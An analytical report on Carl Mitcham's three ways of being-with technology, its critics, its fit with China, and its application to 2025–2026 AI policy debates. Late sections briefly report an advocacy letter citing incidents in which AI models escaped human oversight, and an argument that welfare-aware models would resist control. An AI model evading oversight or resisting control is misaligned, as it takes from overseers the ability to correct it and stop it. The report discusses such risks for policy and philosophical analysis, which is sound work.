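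According to Mitcham, optimism lost its lead in theory after the Industrial Revolution but still dominates practice. Romantic critics have had almost two centuries to make their case, yet their attitude "has yet to take hold as a truly viable way of life". He considers whether modern culture never adopted Romanticism wholeheartedly, or whether people did adopt it and its attempt to steer between skepticism and optimism deprives it of power. He ends the book by asking whether the second explanation is correct.

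Mitcham does not say how ambivalence would have this effect, but the burden of proof may explain it. Ancient skeptics and Baconians each have a rule for deciding about an untested medicine. A Romantic town would both admire and fear the medicine, and would have no rule about who bears the burden of proof. If its citizens can't agree, the people already making the medicine will probably go on making it.

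Mitcham may underrate what the Romantics achieved. Wordsworth called the Lake District "a sort of national property", and some of his admirers helped found the National Trust, the British conservation charity, in 1895. They protected particular places from development, though they did much less to change how most people worked. The comparison with ancient skepticism is also doubtful, because there is little evidence that such skepticism held back technical growth. Mitcham soon extended the worry about weakness to his own profession, discussing "the power and impotence of the philosophy of technology" in a symposium talk, *Notes Toward a Philosophy of Meta-Technology* (1995).

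### Objections from 1995 to 2016

Little has been published about the essay itself. Reviews of the 1990 collection are hard to find, and reviewers of the 1994 book had about three hundred pages of main text to cover, and the essay takes up only the last twenty-five. Most other comments come from blogs and classrooms.

Richard Deitrich (1995), who taught in the Penn State program that Mitcham directed, reviewed the book for the *Journal of Technology Education*. He recommended it but found the epilogue "anticlimactic" and incomplete because it left out a fourth way, "a well traveled way in modernity", which he proposed to call "Post-modern Immersion". He did not define the term. If it means using technology constantly without reflecting on it, Mitcham has a good reply. He says at the start of the book that people in every culture make and use things mostly by habit, so immersion would be the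 ordinary condition that all three attitudes depart from. It would be a fourth attitude if its supporters denied that people have wants, knowledge or a nature apart from their devices, because they would then have a position on all four of Mitcham's aspects that matched none of his three attitudes.

Paul Durbin, who had worked with Mitcham since the 1970s, complained in a 1997 review that Mitcham had written "virtually nothing about the politics of technology" and had dismissed most neo-Marxists as unrealistic. He repeated the objection almost word for word in *In Search of Discourse Synthesis* (2006). Durbin read the epilogue as an appeal to the Romantic way followed by a lament that it had failed, and he did not think this answered his objection.

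Durbin's reading is partly unfair, since Mitcham ends by asking whether Romanticism has "inherent weaknesses" and so is hardly recommending it without reserve. Mitcham's general defense, which Durbin quotes, is that judging particular technologies is crucial but does "not exhaust the challenge of technoscience". That justifies asking broader questions, but not leaving out who decides. In the epilogue Mitcham compares what people think of technology and says little about owners, workers or legislatures, even where his sources discuss them. He could have answered part of Durbin's objection with texts he was already using, since Wordsworth's letter to Fox and the Wanderer's plea for schooling are both political.

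In 2013 a blogger suggested two further categories. The first was the "resistance is futile" attitude, which he called a "Borg Complex" after the villains in *Star Trek*. He thought it resembled Enlightenment optimism in some ways but also departed from it. The second was postmodern pessimism, the historian Leo Marx's term for late twentieth-century disillusionment with technological progress.

Fatalism departs from Bacon's view of the will. Bacon thought people had a duty to develop technology, which makes sense only if they could fail to do it. A fatalist thinks technology will advance whatever anyone wants, so nobody has to argue for or against it. Mitcham's three attitudes all assume a choice, so fatalism is a real gap in his scheme, although his four aspects can describe it. Postmodern pessimism is closer to those three attitudes. It shares the Romantics' disappointment but has less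 of their admiration, and a pessimist who still believed in setting limits would be close to the ancients.

Another difficulty, raised on a university teaching page from 2016, is whether the categories are stable and whether they depend more on context than on history. In one of the page's two examples, an insurer gives employees a discount for logging their workouts in an app that shares the results with their employer. In the other, a student records a teacher's lectures without permission and posts them online as a favor. The same teacher might welcome the recordings and resent the app, in which case the attitude would depend on the situation rather than the historical period.

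Mitcham can accept much of this. He presents the attitudes as ideal types, and he allows that Romanticism may be "a permanent tendency in human nature" as well as a nineteenth-century movement. By his own dates, the attitudes also overlap. Rousseau's attack appeared a year before d'Alembert's introduction to the *Encyclopedia*, and Burke wrote on the sublime a generation before Kant's essay on enlightenment. But if the attitudes coexist in every period, Mitcham cannot explain industrialization simply by saying that one replaced another. He would need to show that optimism became more common or more influential.

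### Coeckelbergh's fascinated Romantics

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh covers many of the same topics in *New Romantic Cyborgs* (2017). In a 2018 review of the book, David Seng wrote that philosophers of technology had not clearly discussed how Romanticism affects people's relationship with technology. Mitcham had done so in 1990, so Seng's remark suggests that the essay had received little notice.

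Coeckelbergh argues that the Romantics were not simply hostile to machines. Seng reports that he finds them both afraid of the new science and fascinated by it, with *Frankenstein* as an example. Mitcham had already granted nearly all of this, using the same novel. Coeckelbergh adds an emphasis on enchantment, the sense of magic that people found in electricity or hypnotism. In his review of *New Romantic Cyborgs*, Andrew Pickering admits he had thought Romanticism was simply opposed to science and technology, and mentions early ballooning as a science that kept its sense of wonder.

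Mitcham and Coeckelbergh differ more about whether Romanticism has taken hold. Mitcham thinks it has not, while Coeckelbergh thinks it largely has. In Coeckelbergh's view, people now pursue freedom, self-expression and authenticity through electronic devices, and companies exploit those desires. Both could be right, because companies can sell Romantic feelings without the Romantic worry that people follow the arts "too far". This would support Mitcham's second explanation, that people did adopt Romanticism but it lacks the power to change what they do.

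Pickering doubts some of the evidence. He finds it hard to credit smartphones with "extraordinary mystical and religious properties", and he notes that Coeckelbergh shifts from treating Romanticism as an attitude people hold to treating it as a quality of objects. The second sense isn't directly relevant to Mitcham's question, since a phone may seem magical even to someone with no Romantic views about technology. Coeckelbergh ultimately criticizes Romanticism as escapist and suggests that skilled engagement with things might get people beyond the opposition between humans and machines.

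### The scheme and China

Mitcham limits his largest historical claims to the West, and his later work on China shows why the limit matters. In *Varieties of Technological Experience* (2018) and *The Question Concerning China* (2021), he discusses the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui. Greek and Hebrew stories set technics against the gods, as when Prometheus steals fire or the builders of Babel try to reach heaven. In the Chinese stories that Hui cites, three divine or half-human figures, Nüwa, Fuxi and Shennong, help create people and give them tools, without any rebellion. Hui uses the term "cosmotechnics" for the way technical activity unites cosmic and moral order.

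If this contrast holds, the ancient entry under "will" in Mitcham's table is specifically Western. China also combined features that he keeps apart. The British biochemist and historian Joseph Needham argued that China led the world in science and technology from about 500 BCE to 1500 CE, and Mitcham adds that Chinese inventions caused no major break in the culture. The Chinese therefore invented a great deal without adopting Bacon's program, and kept technics subordinate without treating it as a revolt against heaven.

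The contrast is too neat, however. In one ancient Chinese myth, Gun steals a magical, self-expanding soil from the supreme god to stop a flood, and the god has him killed. According to Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, tales of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) raised fears of destruction beyond human control, and early Confucians and Daoists debated whether people should only imitate nature.

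*What Went Wrong with the West*, a book edited by Levi Checketts and published in June 2026, takes up Mitcham's later interest in China. Its contributors include Chinese, European and American scholars, and Mitcham wrote the introductory essay. The publisher describes a Chinese philosophy of technology "in dialogue with the West, but not subordinate to it". The description does not mention the three ways, so it can't be read as a judgment on them. Lisa Borchert-Wright raises a related problem in *Modernity As a Conversation* (2026), warning that treating modernity as universal may mean recognizing only the European kind. Her warning could apply to Mitcham's essay, since two of its three attitudes are named after European movements.

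Parts of the scheme do apply outside Europe. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, a gardener carries water to his field in a jar. A passing student of Confucius tells him about a device that would water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows of it but would be ashamed to use it, because he believes people who use machines acquire scheming hearts. He makes the ancient argument that technology corrupts character, but the story involves no quarrel between people and gods. The ancient attitudes to will and to activity, which Mitcham groups in a single type, can therefore occur separately.

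## Attitudes toward AI in 2025 and 2026 compared with the three ways

Mitcham's essay does not discuss artificial intelligence, and nobody appears to have published an application of the three ways to it. The comparison below is therefore original to this report. It classifies arguments rather than people, since one person may use several types.

Mitcham's reported remarks give little guidance on attitudes toward AI. In *Philosophy, Ethics, and Technology*, Farooqui describes a public conversation from 2019 or 2020 in which Mitcham listed human-made threats to civilization, including nuclear disaster, pandemics, nanotechnology and climate change. Farooqui does not name AI among them. Mitcham also said that democracies had failed to deal with such threats and looked to authoritarian governments instead.

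### Van de Poel on who controls technology

*Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (Ibo van de Poel, 2020) adopts Mitcham's distinction between humanities and engineering philosophy of technology but does not use the three ways. It instead distinguishes three views on whether technology or society controls the other. Determinists think that technology develops by its own laws and determines what happens to society. Others think that people make technology and can design their values into it. Van de Poel prefers a "co-evolutionary" view, in which technology and society shape each other, some developments become very hard to redirect, and new devices have effects that nobody foresaw.

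This is close to the question of priority that Mitcham set aside at the start of his essay, so the two schemes group attitudes differently. Van de Poel counts as determinist both a government that funds AI because its competitors will do so anyway, reasoning he remarks is partly self-fulfilling, and Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. Mitcham would separate the two, because the government welcomes the technology and Hawking fears it.

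Part of van de Poel's account is out of date. He wrote that determinist pessimists usually see no way out except to abandon modern technology, and that warnings like Hawking's offer few ideas for improving AI. By 2026 many people with the same fear had detailed demands. In September, advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. These groups share Hawking's fear, but they think people can still control the technology.

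### Who has to make the case about AI

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this is a ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until both conditions were met.

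The conditions resemble the two questions that Xenophon's Socrates kept separate. Scientists can judge whether anyone knows how to build a controllable system, but the signatories leave the question of whether to build it to the public. Socrates left that kind of question to the gods. Given his view of democracies, Mitcham might have objected to leaving it to the public.

The signatories differ from Mitcham's ancients in other ways. The ancients would accept a dangerous technology if people needed it to survive, but the Statement makes no such exception. It also gives no religious reason, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* mentions religious leaders among those who signed. The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories includes the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the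 singer Kate Bush. They are very unlikely to share a philosophy of technology, but they all accepted the same argument about who bears the burden of proof.

In a speech in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He did not dismiss every worry about safety, but his argument implies that a restriction needs a justification and that delay is itself a harm, as Bacon argued of people who refuse new remedies.

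Within eighteen months, Vance's own administration was reviewing models before their release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites OpenAI's announcement that it was limiting new model launches to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, 2026, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The review was officially voluntary. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, records a complaint from five Democratic senators that the standards were opaque. If the senators were right, developers had to satisfy the government without knowing its criteria, and neither the ancient nor the Baconian rule describes that situation.

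One of those senators, Adam Schiff of California, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The approval requirement sounds like ancient skepticism, but it applies at release, much as the fellows of Bacon's Salomon's House invent first and decide afterward what to make public. The main difference is that Bacon's experts decide for themselves, while Schiff would give the decision to a government regulator. The Statement on Superintelligence departs further from Bacon because it would stop development itself.

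Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, sees both "great opportunity for scientific advancement" and an existential threat in AI. He argues that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. He thus combines something like the Romantics' mixed feelings with a definite rule about the burden of proof. Ambivalent people can adopt such a rule, although their ambivalence doesn't determine which one. This weakens the idea that Romanticism has had little practical effect because ambivalent people have no such rule.

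Supporters of stricter rules still argue as if they had the burden of proof. The groups in ARI's letter cite whistleblowers and a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight. This is the kind of evidence a Baconian demands, and the groups use it to try to persuade the Senate to stop demanding such evidence. A strict ancient skeptic would not need the incidents, because uncertainty alone would count against release.

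Van de Poel uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why such evidence tends to come late. While a technology is new, people could still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. He suggests introducing AI gradually through small, guided experiments, as doctors test drugs before general use. This is a good approach for an AI tutor or a diagnostic program, but a poor one for superintelligence if the signatories are right to fear that people could not control it, because a trial is safe only if someone can stop it.

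### One case for each aspect

**Will.** Schiff complains that AI is disrupting the economy and everyday life faster than even the AI labs thought possible. A company could respond by delaying the training of its next model until it has improved its security.

Xenophon's Socrates wanted his companions to acquire moderation before ability, and the company would be following a similar order. But the delay would not imply that wanting to build such systems is a mistake, since the company would still intend to train the model. Mitcham's entries on the will concern whether people should want technology and what else that desire crowds out, not how fast they should pursue it. Wordsworth's complaint that people follow the arts "too far" comes closest, but it concerns extent rather than speed.

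**Activity.** A survey might find that young people who treat an AI program as a friend are lonelier than those who do not. One would expect this if the Romantics were right that technology weakens the bonds of affection.

The same pattern would appear if lonely people look for company wherever they can find it. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true. Wordsworth's letter to Fox had the same weakness. A study that followed people from before they first used an AI companion would provide better evidence, and a study that assigned companions at random would provide stronger evidence still.

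**Knowledge.** If students learned more when an AI program explained a subject or set them exercises than when it did the work for them, that would fit Bacon's theory of knowledge better than it would fit enthusiasm for AI.

Bacon and Diderot thought that people learn by working on things, so by their reasoning, people would learn less when a machine does the work. Someone can therefore use an Enlightenment argument against a new device. This argument does not answer Plato's question about wisdom, because a student might do better on every test without becoming any wiser.

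An essay in Aeon describes a more Romantic dispute about knowledge, between "naive rationalism", which holds that more data and computing power will close the gap between machines and people, and "popular romanticism", which holds that machines will always lack something, such as emotion or imagination. The second view descends from Coleridge, whom the essay mentions. But the essay places Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is prominent for predicting AI catastrophe, among the rationalists, because he thinks that probability theory and decision theory can completely formalize reason. In Mitcham's terms, Yudkowsky holds a modern view of knowledge and something close to the ancient view of the will to technology. The mechanistic view of the mind even adds to the fear of catastrophe, since engineers might be able to build a mind and improve it without limit if it is only a mechanism.

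**Objects.** In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, replied to this line of thinking by arguing that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard. TechSpot later reported that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

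Only the argument about consciousness belongs under objects. It resembles the ancient view because it denies an artifact something that living things have. Hobbes and La Mettrie make that denial harder to sustain, because if an animal is a machine, being a machine does not rule out suffering. They don't show that any existing program suffers, and a mechanist could still say that today's models are the wrong kind of machine. The argument about control concerns the effects of a belief, and it would still apply even if the belief were true.

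### Cryptography and Wiener's refusal

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their work with AI had exposed weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency then urged "immediate" action to upgrade standards. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in the research.

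Like Norbert Wiener in 1947, the companies denied that they must share what they know with anyone who asks. But Wiener distrusted the people in power and withheld his work from the military and its suppliers. The companies are guarding against people who might gain power. They took their findings to the state, kept them from everyone else, and continued the work, which is nearly the practice of Salomon's House.

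### Concern, excitement and use

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were "more concerned than excited", 10% were "more excited than concerned", and 38% were "equally concerned and excited". In the same survey, 62% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week.

The 38% who said they were about equally concerned and excited do not necessarily share the uneasiness of Mitcham's Romantics. One person might give that answer after weighing better medicine against lost jobs. Another might be excited about translation and alarmed by weapons. Somebody with no settled opinion could choose it as the middle option. Mitcham's Romantics have mixed feelings because they believe technology expresses human creativity and, through the same energy, stifles other forms of it. To identify people who hold this view,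 a survey would have to ask why they are both concerned and excited.

Even reasoned ambivalence need not be Romantic. In *AI Ambivalence*, Basgier thinks AI can do some good for some writers and researchers, and he wants students to learn how it works. He is also unsettled by its biases, environmental damage, and political and cognitive risks. "One can be troubled by a technology and still engage with it," he writes. Most of his position is a list of benefits and harms that an Enlightenment thinker like Hume could have drawn up.

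The figures for use seem to support Mitcham's claim that optimism governs practice whatever people think. The support is weak, because people may use AI only when an employer expects it or a search engine includes it. General concern about AI also does not show where people put the burden of proof. Greg Colbourn, commenting on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted a poll that measured this more directly. In that poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI at least until there is proof that it is safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

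### Where the fit fails

Mitcham's types are attitudes to technology in general, while much of the AI debate concerns one kind of technology. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, singles out "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A signatory could consistently hold Bacon's default for medical software and the ancient default for superintelligence. The ancient and Romantic types can accommodate such distinctions fairly easily, since Socrates would consult the gods about each undertaking and Wordsworth accepted some railways and fought another. The Enlightenment type cannot, because Mitcham defines it by the refusal to judge projects one at a time.

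Systems that act on their own pose a deeper difficulty for Mitcham's diagram, in which will and knowledge are inside the human being and lead to activity, which leads to objects. In *More than a tool*, Vacura (2025) argues that artificial neural networks break with earlier machines because they are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable, and that this forces people to rethink what an instrument is. Holtgrave (2025) takes the opposite view in *An Agent or a Tool?*, using the arts as his example. He argues that humans still do the same things, "only by different means".

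Holtgrave's view would leave Mitcham's diagram intact. It is convincing for an artist who tries prompts until a picture looks right, but less so for the incidents in ARI's letter. Someone chose to build and run those models, though perhaps nobody wanted what a model did after it escaped oversight. The diagram has no arrow for activity that starts from an object. Adding one would show that a person's intention no longer accounts for each step, without implying that models have wishes or experiences. A critic could then ask about the will to make such objects as well as the will to use them.

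AI companions complicate the idea of being-with. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* separates instruments, which people use with skill, from devices, which deliver a result through hidden machinery, and adds "companion-relations", which simulate human presence or substitute for it. It explains these relations by the appearance of agency and personhood that language-based AI produces. Mitcham applied Heidegger's word for living with people to tools, whereas the user of a companion gives a tool a person's place. In Heidegger's workshop, the hammer refers the carpenter to other people, such as a workmate or the future occupants of the house. A companion may refer its user to nobody else, and none of Mitcham's three attitudes includes a view on whether that counts as company.
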